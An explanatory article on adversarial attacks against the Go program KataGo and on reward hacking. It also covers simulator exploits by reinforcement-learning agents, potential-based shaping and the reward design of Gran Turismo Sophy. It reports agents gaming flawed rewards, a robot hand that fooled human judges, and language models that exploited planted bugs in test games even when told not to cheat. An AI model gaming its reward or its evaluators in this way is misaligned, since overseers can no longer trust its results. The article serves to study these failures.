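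A strong human would count the points and respond in time, but KataGo often keeps playing elsewhere because its network rates the ring as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, analyses one game on the accompanying website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In that game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent by move 9, and the adversary began building the doomed-looking group at move 20. KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

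More search helps, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

KataGo had the passing fix in the first two tests but not in the last two. The fix makes little difference, since the adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo without the fix, searching 4,096 positions per move. The adversary searched only 600 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, which is too slow for an ordinary game.

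Search probably helps so little because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Unless the search reaches the capture, it repeats the network's mistake. The second adversary took more compute to train than the first, at about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, but it still lost to amateurs.

Wu suspects that KataGo makes this mistake because its network has learned patterns that work for ordinary groups and applies them to rings, which rarely come up in training, though he adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks make it. Players use a similar shortcut when judging whether a group will survive. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. But some apparent eyes are false, since the opponent can force the owner to fill them in. To spot these, players often check the four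 points diagonally next to the eye, which is usually false if the opponent holds two of them. This shortcut can fail when a group loops back on itself, because its stones may connect around the loop.

People can learn the adversary's strategy. Pelrine, an amateur, studied its games and then used the same plan without a computer's help. *Human games*, another page on the project's site, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a top professional would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine could do this because the program plays one kind of position badly, although it is otherwise so strong that the world's best player needs a head start against it.

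Other players have since used circular traps against several other leading programs. The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. It still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, and the predictions were often wrong, whereas Pelrine understood the idea behind the trap and could adapt it.

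### Why self-play left the gap

Self-play did not remove this weakness, though there is a good argument that it should have. If one copy of KataGo found a way to trap the other, it would win more games, and training would reinforce the trap. The other copy would then lose until it learned to defend itself. Enough repetitions of this process should leave no weakness an opponent could use.

This is a theorem for an idealised form of self-play. Exploitability measures how much more the best possible opponent can score against a policy than against perfect play. In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, but an adversary's score against a policy gives a lower bound.

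Rock-paper-scissors shows both how the theorem works and how simpler training can fail. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose each new version of a program learns the best reply to the previous version. The first plays rock, the second paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Every version has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who plays the right move beats it in every game. The program still seems to improve steadily, because each version beats the previous one in every game.

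KataGo can lose to weak players because strength in Go is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, but scissors don't beat rock. A ranking on a single scale can't describe this.

Now suppose each new version learns the best reply to the average of all earlier versions, which game theorists call fictitious play. In the table below, the program switches to a new move when two replies are equally good.

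| Round | New move | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |

After round 3, for example, the average is one-third rock and two-thirds paper. An opponent who always plays scissors wins two-thirds of the games and loses one-third, for an average gain of 1/3 per game. As the rounds continue, the average approaches an even mix of the three moves, which no opponent can exploit.

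Fictitious play requires the best reply in every round, and finding one in Go would mean solving a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions. KataGo instead makes small improvements based on the positions that come up when it plays itself. To discover the circular trap, one copy would have to build a group that its own network rates as lost and then play dozens of moves that look bad. Random noise in training sometimes leads it to try an odd move, but rarely a whole series of them. If a ring did appear by chance, both copies would misjudge it in the same way, so the side that could capture it might never try.

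The result was still a surprise. Wang and colleagues cite Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), who argued that non-transitivity in games such as Go mostly affects weak players and fades as skill increases. The adversary is a counterexample, because it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

How much self-play suffers from this depends on the game. *GARIP* (2026) compares plain self-play with methods that pull the policy towards a reference strategy, and measures robustness by training a new opponent against the finished policy. Using a running average as the reference helped in games where plain self-play cycled through strategies. In a game without such cycles, plain self-play was the hardest method to exploit, and the new opponent won only about 25 per cent of the time. But in Hex, a board game about connecting two sides, the new opponent won 89 to 96 per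 cent of games against every method. None of these programs used search, so the results are little direct evidence about KataGo, but they show that preventing cycling does not necessarily make a program robust in a large game.

Few drivers look for ways to make another car crash, so a weakness like KataGo's may be less likely to cause trouble in a car trained by self-play. If it did, though, the result could be a death rather than a lost game of Go.

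### Three attempts at a defence

The circular trap is easy to explain to a beginner, so it seemed that developers could train Go programs to avoid it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing so in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They then trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defence that stops only the old attack is of little use.

The first defence was to train on circular positions directly. Wu had begun this in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-built positions in which the trap was under way. He later added positions that players found online, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The training worked well against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move.

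Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, using about half as much additional compute as its original training had taken. It won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, with a slightly different version of the same trap. Tseng and colleagues moved on to newer networks, and an updated adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at the same search setting. In February 2024 Wu added examples of the latest attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng's team trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network with a larger, longer ring. Overall, further training brought the original adversary's win rate from 0 back up to as much as 92 per cent, using 8 per cent of the compute that had gone into the defence.

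Tseng and colleagues found another weakness, which they called the gift attack. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no good reason. It then needs to capture one stone in return, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is strange because the network's input marks the moves this rule forbids, and the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule. The adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above the 64 that the team estimated KataGo needs for superhuman play. Training the adversary took 6 per cent as much compute as training KataGo, but the adversary did less well when KataGo searched more.

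The second defence repeated the cycle of attack and defence nine times. In each round, KataGo trained until it could reliably beat the latest adversary, playing 18 per cent of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained to beat the new KataGo. By the end, KataGo beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, usually losing only a few per cent of games.

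However, the last adversary beat the defended program in up to 90 per cent of games. It had used 26 per cent as much compute as that program, nearly double the 14 per cent for the original attack on the undefended one. Another adversary used less than 5 per cent. The defence was useful mainly when KataGo had time to search, since this adversary won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

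For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo and the other programs that were vulnerable to the trap all used convolutional networks, which Wu had suggested might be the cause. The team trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This program was weaker than KataGo but won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played it, still beat it in 2.5 per cent of games, and a version of the adversary with further training won 78 per cent.

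All three defences can be compared at 65,536 positions per move. The figure for December 2023 comes from *Positional adversarial training* on the same project's website.

| Defence | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 network | 27% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 network | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

These figures don't rank the defences, because each adversary was trained separately and the transformer program was a weaker player to begin with. But none of the defences came close to matching human players, who can usually avoid the trap after seeing it a few times.

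One reader of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, wondered whether some of the newer attacks relied less on circular groups than on delaying the loss until it was too far ahead for the search to find. Wu replied that the attacks on the nine-round program and on the transformer still used circular groups. If he is right, KataGo learned to avoid the many versions of the trap it had seen but did not learn the general idea.

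With the type of network ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An opponent with the same strengths and habits gives a program little reason to explore unfamiliar positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, as some programs for other games do. The evidence for this approach is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes tests of such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. The methods usually produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

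Another obstacle is the compute needed to find new attacks. In the nine-round experiment, this took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. A defender who wants to find every variation before attackers do has to run this search, while an attacker needs only one variation that works.

### KataGo in 2026

Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong, thanks to the added training examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Groups can differ in size, in the number of empty points around them and in how many of those points they share, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. There are too many combinations to cover by hand, so he expects the network will still misjudge some large ring with the right mix of features.

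KataGo's software has also changed. Its release notes, which run through version 1.16.5 (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026), include an April 2025 update that makes the search examine both passing and playing on whenever a pass would end the game. This should help against the first adversary's trick. The notes list no specific fix for circular groups, though any such fix would more likely come from new training data than from the software.

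A bigger change came in August 2026, when KataGo released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed and fewer errors in complicated fights. The new networks may also handle rings better. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was vulnerable to the trap, but they left open the possibility that a much deeper one would not be. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against an adversary trained to beat them.

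## CoastRunners and hide-and-seek: exploiting the score and exploiting the simulator

KataGo falls for circular traps because they rarely came up in its training, although the rules and scoring it learned from were sound. In two older OpenAI experiments, agents became very good at scoring by exploiting flaws in the reward or the simulator. In 2016 the reward let a boat-racing agent get high scores without finishing the race, and in 2019 the simulated physics let agents playing hide-and-seek win by moving in ways that real objects can't.

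### The boat that circled a lagoon

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers used these points as the reward. They had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a boat with a high score would also finish the race.

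The agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle there, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing its laps to hit each one just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, and a boat circling the lagoon hits one every 5 seconds while a racing boat hits one every 6 seconds. The racing boat finishes after 120 seconds, ending the game. In that time the circling boat collects 240 points and the racing boat 200, the same 20 per cent difference that OpenAI reported.

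If the discount factor is γ per second, circling forever has a discounted return of

10γ⁵ + 10γ¹⁰ + 10γ¹⁵ + … = 10γ⁵ / (1 − γ⁵),

and racing has a return of

10γ⁶ + 10γ¹² + … + 10γ¹²⁰ = 10γ⁶(1 − γ¹²⁰) / (1 − γ⁶).

With γ = 0.99, circling is worth 194.0 and racing 112.7, a difference of 81.3. If the designers added a bonus for finishing, it would arrive after 120 seconds, when discounting has reduced each point to γ¹²⁰, or 0.299. Racing would become the better policy only if the bonus were larger than 81.3 / 0.299, or about 272 points, which is more than all 20 targets on the course are worth together.

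The answer depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor per second | Circling forever | Racing, without a bonus | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 11.3 | about 950,000 |
| 0.99 | 194 | 113 | about 272 |
| 0.999 | 1,994 | 188 | about 2,040 |

A far-sighted agent needs a large bonus because it counts the points from many future laps. A very short-sighted agent needs an enormous one because a reward two minutes away is worth almost nothing to it. Without discounting, circling forever has an infinite return, so no bonus is large enough. A time limit would make the return finite, but the best policy might then be to circle until there was just enough time left to finish.

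OpenAI suggested several remedies. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could also judge the agent's behaviour, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Or an agent could learn from many similar games what a racing game usually rewards. But OpenAI warned that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as unimportant elsewhere.

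A reward based on human judgement can be exploited too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones where it seemed closest to grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

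### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

A system that has just started learning would rarely earn a bonus for finishing, so designers often add shaping rewards for progress, but these can produce the same circling. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a system learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

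Klassen's (2016) slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give a simplified version. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with the goal just beyond the last one. Each move along the row scores −1, and reaching the goal scores 100. If the designers add 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward scores −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back still scores −1. The bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, so without discounting it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

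Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the safe form of shaping, which rewards only changes in a state's potential. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, an agent that moves from s to s′ receives the usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's example, the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, a move forward still adds 3 points, but a move back now subtracts 3. The two cancel, so going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before the designers added anything.

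The same is true of any closed loop. Suppose the agent goes from state A to B, then to C and back to A. Without discounting, the added rewards are

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels, however long the loop is. With discounting, a single loop doesn't generally cancel, but the terms between the start and end of a path still do. Over n steps, from state s₀ to state sₙ, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

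γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

The boat's targets could work this way if the potential were 10 points for each target currently down. Ignoring discounting, the boat would gain 10 points for hitting a target and lose 10 when it reappeared, so circling would earn nothing in the long run. With discounting and the potential set to zero at the end of the game, the targets would add the same amount to circling and racing, so any positive finishing bonus would make racing better, whereas the example above needed 272 points.

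DeepMind (2020) describes the original targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the best policy. This describes the targets' effect fairly, but it assumes an underlying reward for finishing the race quickly. OpenAI used the game's score as the whole reward. Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy for the underlying reward unchanged, so it would have helped little unless the researchers also added a reward for finishing.

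Under the theorem, a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen adds that the same holds for near-optimal policies. Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary in general. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may give a worse policy the highest total reward.

The guarantee is only that the best policy for the original reward stays the best, and that reward may itself be wrong. It doesn't ensure that training will find this policy, or find it faster. The best potential would be the return that an optimal policy can expect from each state, but designers who knew this would have little need for training. In practice they use a rough estimate, such as the distance to the goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms,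 adding a potential-based reward is the same as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. The potential is therefore an initial guess, and a bad guess can slow learning.

The formula's guarantee can also fail when an episode ends. If a crash ends a driving episode and the car keeps the potential it had built up, a crash near the destination can score better than one near the start. Setting the potential to zero in every final state avoids this.

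### Shelters, ramps and a surprise

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) built a game of hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, rooms, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab nearby objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents could see only what was in front of them and in their line of sight, but range sensors also measured the distance to surrounding objects.

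Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned any reward, so the hiders had time to prepare. After that, every hider gained 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. An agent also lost 10 points if it strayed too far outside the arena. Agents earned no reward for touching a box, building anything or using a ramp.

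The agents learned through self-play. They all used the same network, but each acted on its own observations. Their strategies appeared in a clear order. The table is based on Baker and colleagues, except for the figure for the last strategy, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019).

| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
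| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| About 458 million | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

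Each strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. A ramp is useless to a seeker until there is a shelter to get into, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps away until seekers start using them. After about 270 million more games, the seekers found a way around the locked ramps, which the researchers had expected to be the final strategy.

The hiders also learned to divide the work, often carrying separate boxes to the building site. Teams of two and three locked 25 and 36 per cent more boxes, respectively, than a single hider. The agents developed all six strategies when the walls, object positions and starting places were random, but only two when the researchers removed the walls and fixed everything else.

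Shelters and ramps are useful inventions that rely on features the designers put there on purpose, and they would work with real boxes in a real yard. But the agents did not learn a general shelter-building skill that they could easily reuse elsewhere. When Baker and colleagues later trained them to build a shelter around a fixed cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than a network with no hide-and-seek experience and ended up no better at the task.

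In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while they were still frozen during the preparation time, and boxed them in. The third hider stayed back during the pushing, then brought a box to close the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. No rule prohibited pushing the seekers during this time, so the hiders could earn their reward this way without exploiting faulty physics.

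### Riding on boxes

Agents could ride on a box, which the team called "box surfing", because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could grab it and push itself forward, taking the box with it. A person standing on a real box can't propel it steadily across the floor, because they have nothing outside the box to push against.

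The agents found other flaws too. Dharna and colleagues describe how hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the arena at an angle that forced them through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Packt Hub reported at the time that seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

In early versions of hide-and-seek, the arena had no boundary, and hiders sometimes picked up an object to block the seekers' view and ran away with it indefinitely. This was possible because of the missing boundary, not a flaw in the simulated physics, since running away from a slow-starting opponent also works in reality. The designers added walls and a penalty for straying too far.

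Box surfing also changed how the hiders played. Their final strategy, locking every box, made sense only because seekers could ride the boxes. Teams of one or two hiders often lacked the time to lock them all, so their reward kept falling even after they had learned the defence. In self-play, a flaw that only one side exploits can still shape what both sides learn, and an agent may spend much of its effort defending against something that could never happen outside the simulator.

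### A wrong reward or a wrong world

A policy's return depends on the reward function and on the world, meaning the rules by which an action leads from one state to the next. In CoastRunners, the world was the game itself and the boat moved as the game allowed, but the reward was wrong because points for targets were a poor measure of racing. In hide-and-seek, the reward was as intended, since a surfing seeker did find the hiders. The problem was the simulator, which was meant to resemble physical reality but allowed movements that are impossible in it.

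One way to tell the two apart is to correct one part at a time and leave the other alone:

| Behaviour | Same reward, accurate world | Same world, intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Circling the lagoon | Still scores well | Fails, because the boat never finishes |
| Surfing on a box | Fails, because the box doesn't move | Succeeds, because the seeker finds the hiders |

The two kinds of exploit need different tests. A policy that exploits one simulator's physics will usually do worse in a second simulator without the same flaw, so the drop in score reveals the problem. But the circling boat would score just as well in a perfectly accurate copy of CoastRunners. Detecting that problem requires watching the boat or measuring something other than the reward, such as how often the boat finishes the race.

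The two kinds of exploit also call for different fixes, although designers can sometimes choose whether to change the reward or the environment. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment define the task together. They point out that the boat would probably not have learned to circle on a course without a lagoon or with a different layout of targets. The game's designers could have removed the loophole by making each target appear only once, without changing the points per target.

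Two experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, which Dharna and colleagues also recount, show how close the two kinds of exploit can be. Researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some shields recharge, so the agents stopped finishing off these units and let the shields recover to damage them again. This was a reward problem much like the lagoon. After the researchers closed this loophole, agents that trained without shaping rewards learned to walk out of the area in which they had control. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle quite well for them. The researchers fixed this by changing how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues say they would have counted the exploit as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving. The Tartu car that drove round the line at a red light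 is a similar case, since its designers could either lengthen the line or penalise the detour.

The choice of repair matters, however, because a penalty for one trick may leave the underlying flaw open to others. If the researchers had penalised seekers for standing on boxes, agents could still have pushed themselves along without touching the ground elsewhere. Correcting the force would remove the cause, but it takes more work and may slow the simulator.

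Flaws in a simulator can be even harder to fix when the simulator is learned rather than programmed by a human. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the shooting game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside this imitation. The agent found movements that stopped the monsters from ever firing, and even some that made fireballs disappear as they formed. These movements had no such effect in the real game. The network predicted poorly in situations it had rarely seen, and training strongly favored movements that led to such situations, because the agent could score there without danger.

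A simulator can mislead designers even when policies don't use such obvious tricks. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, trained 2,304 walking policies for a simulated four-legged robot. They picked ten whose simulated speeds ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres per second, and ran each on the physical robot without further training. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came sixth on the real robot. Ordinary inaccuracies in a simulator, for instance in friction, can change the order. Still, anyone who trains thousands of policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated score is partly selecting for policies that benefit from the simulator's errors.

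Better learning algorithms do not remove these problems, and may even uncover flaws that weaker ones missed. In a 2024 experiment by Klissarov and colleagues, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It was credited with success in 40 per cent of games, while earlier methods had often failed. The researchers found that it had stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mold and eaten it. This made it hallucinate, so that monsters took on random appearances, and eventually one next to it looked like the Oracle. The program that awarded the points checked only the appearance. Hallucination is a normal part of NetHack, so the flaw was in the reward, not the simulator. Previous agents had trained in the same environment without finding this loophole.

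Current AI systems still exploit such flaws in games. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on text games with loopholes planted so that a program could detect every use of them. In five of the games, the models could read the source code, which contained a bug. On average, they exploited it in 34.8 per cent of test runs, each made up of three games, with rates ranging from 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50 per cent for Qwen3.6 Plus. In further tests with five models and several kinds of loophole, most models cheated more as the games got harder. Telling them not to cheat reduced the cheating but did not stop it. These models could read about the bug, whereas the boat and the seekers found theirs by trial and error, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often a driving policy would exploit its simulator.

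## Gran Turismo Sophy: learning to race fairly

Gran Turismo is a series of realistic racing games for the PlayStation. In 2020 Sony AI, Sony's AI research arm, set out to train an agent, GT Sophy, that could beat the game's best players. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how it did so. The game records who wins, but racing drivers also expect fair conduct from each other, and referees called stewards judge this case by case. They accept a little accidental contact, but may penalise a driver whose contact ruins another's race. OpenAI could have fixed its CoastRunners reward by basing it on finishing the race, but Sony AI had no such easy fix because nobody had written the stewards' judgement down as a formula.

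### What the agent saw and did

Ten times a second, GT Sophy received a list of numbers describing its own motion and tyres, the shape of the track for roughly the next six seconds of driving, and the position, speed and acceleration of nearby cars. It had one control for steering and another for throttle and brake combined. It also received a number indicating when it had touched another car, but not who was at fault.

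GT Sophy had some unfair advantages over its human opponents. It could see behind itself as clearly as ahead, and it responded in about 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the usual figure of 200 to 250 for professional athletes. But fast reactions don't explain its speed, because it still set superhuman lap times when the team retrained it on one track with an added delay of up to 250 milliseconds. Human players had some advantages too. For example, they could change gear and see the whole of another car, which GT Sophy perceived only as a moving point.

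### Training without human driving

GT Sophy learned without any recordings of human driving. Its training algorithm used policy and critic networks. The critic estimates the return from each action, and training shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated returns. GT Sophy's critic predicted a spread of possible returns instead of only the average. Without this feature, GT Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap time on the Lago Maggiore track.

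The game runs only in real time, so the team collected experience on 10 to 20 consoles at once, with up to 20 cars on each. Driving alone, GT Sophy learned to get round the track within hours. After a day or two it was faster than 95 per cent of the players in a public database, and it then trained for at least nine more days, gaining tenths of a second. In July 2021 three top players each tried to beat its time on a different track, and lost by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds.

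Racing against others was harder, and plain self-play did not prepare the agent for it. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that has trained only against copies of itself doesn't expect this, so it hits the back of the human's car and gets the penalty. In Go, by contrast, a player's weak move hurts only that player. The team therefore trained GT Sophy against a mix of opponents, using well-behaved agents from earlier experiments and the game's own, slower computer drivers.

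Some skills can also be practised only when an opponent is in the right position. In a slingshot pass, a driver follows closely behind a rival, where there is less air resistance, and uses the extra speed to pull out and overtake. This opportunity may not come up in a whole race. If the rivals in training always keep right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. A retired competitive player helped the team pick the most important situations on each track, and the team built practice scenarios around them, with some opponents programmed to follow set paths. Human expertise therefore shaped what GT Sophy practised, even though it had no human driving to copy.

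### The eight reward terms

Wurman and colleagues tuned the weights of these terms by hand for each track:

| Term | What it counts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the track's centre line, but none while off course | Makes the agent drive fast |
| Off-course penalty | Time with at least three tyres out of bounds, multiplied by speed or its square | Discourages cutting corners |
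| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by speed squared | Keeps the agent off the walls |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Tyres sliding in a different direction from where they point | Helps it learn to control the car; not used on the Sarthe track |
| Passing bonus | Metres gained or lost relative to each nearby car | Rewards overtaking and defending |
| Any-collision penalty | Any contact with another car, whoever caused it | Discourages collisions in general |
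| Rear-end penalty | The squared difference in speed when hitting a car in front | Discourages a common way of making others crash |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | Hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or colliding in a curve unless hit from behind | Adds a cost for collisions that are probably the agent's fault; used only at Sarthe |

Several reward terms are meant to block shortcuts. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), which uses a similar reward, explains that without a wall penalty a car could use the walls to change direction quickly.

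As with potential-based shaping, an agent can't accumulate the passing bonus by repeatedly falling back and overtaking. An agent that moves from 10 metres behind a rival to 5 metres ahead gains 15 points before weighting, and loses them if the rival regains those 15 metres. The bonus was necessary because an agent rewarded only for progress would follow a fast opponent, earning points without risking a crash.

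### Between ramming and pulling over

An agent rewarded only for progress and passing loses only speed from contact, so its best policy can be to push a slower car out of the way. When Wurman and colleagues removed the collision penalties in a test, the agents became much more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them far too unsporting.

A heavy penalty for any contact causes the opposite problem, excessive caution. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes an agent trained with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass and then drove round alone. This was sensible under its reward because another driver might hit it, and it would lose points even if that driver was to blame.

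The right penalty for contact depends on the agent's skill. In an invented example, each metre gained is worth 1 point. On a narrow stretch, shoving a rival aside gains 25 metres compared with staying behind. On a wider one, a clean pass gains 20 metres but has a 10 per cent chance of accidental contact. The penalty must exceed 25 points to deter shoving but stay below 200, or the agent will give up clean passes too. For a clumsier agent that makes contact in half of its attempts at a clean pass, the upper limit drops to 40.

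The first agents that Sony AI tested against strong players at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, were penalised for every collision. These agents braked too readily and gave way when other cars approached. The team then tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. It considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled examples, so it wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. The agent found a way to hit opponents without being penalised under every version of these rules.

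Just over a week before the first public event, agents trained in this way rammed the test drivers and blocked them aggressively. The testers warned that stewards would disqualify them. The team changed the reward to combine a small penalty for any collision with larger penalties for the worst kinds. The small penalty applied regardless of blame, which closed the loopholes. The larger ones discouraged clear misconduct without making the agent avoid other cars altogether.

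This small penalty didn't bring back the earlier timidity. Sony AI attributes this to better driving and better training opponents. In a later experiment, the team used the same reward function to train five agents against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them against the version of GT Sophy that competed in October 2021. Agents trained only against the game's computer drivers caused many collisions. Those trained against aggressive agents learned to stay away from other cars and weren't competitive. Training against a mixture of computer drivers and well-behaved agents gave the best results for both collisions and competitiveness.

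The team also selected among trained policies to produce a fair driver. Policies kept changing slightly even after their overall performance had levelled off, so the team saved thousands of them and filtered them by lap time, collisions and performance in set situations. A committee then watched videos of the best candidates, and test drivers raced the finalists. GT Sophy's sportsmanship therefore came partly from people who could recognise fair driving but couldn't define it precisely enough to put it in the reward.

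### Two events in 2021

On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced against four of the world's best players on three tracks. First place earned 10 points and last place earned 1. Points were doubled for the final race, at Sarthe, a long, fast track modelled on the Le Mans circuit. A copy of GT Sophy won each of the first two races, but the human team won overall by 86 points to 70. The agents received two collision penalties and a warning, and the humans received one penalty.

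Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends that, after hearing that the agent was too aggressive, the team lost because it was too timid. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the defeat to three faults, two of which were forms of timidity:

- One car spun off because each agent had two policies, one for driving alone and one for traffic. It switched between them in the middle of a corner, and the traffic policy couldn't handle the speed at which the other had entered. The team replaced both with a single, deeper network.
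- GT Sophy drove too slowly when a rival was 40 to 80 metres ahead. It had rarely met this situation in training and relied on a signal that merely showed whether a car was somewhere in front. The team removed the signal and added practice at catching up.
- On the last lap at Sarthe, Tomoaki Yamanaka passed a GT Sophy car that had just passed him, and it braked as he did so. Its training opponents had been too slow to fight back after being overtaken. The team trained stronger ones and added a test for this kind of braking.

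Loopholes in the reward had caused the ramming before the event. These faults came more from what the agent had practised and how the team had built it, so a better formula for fairness would not have fixed them.

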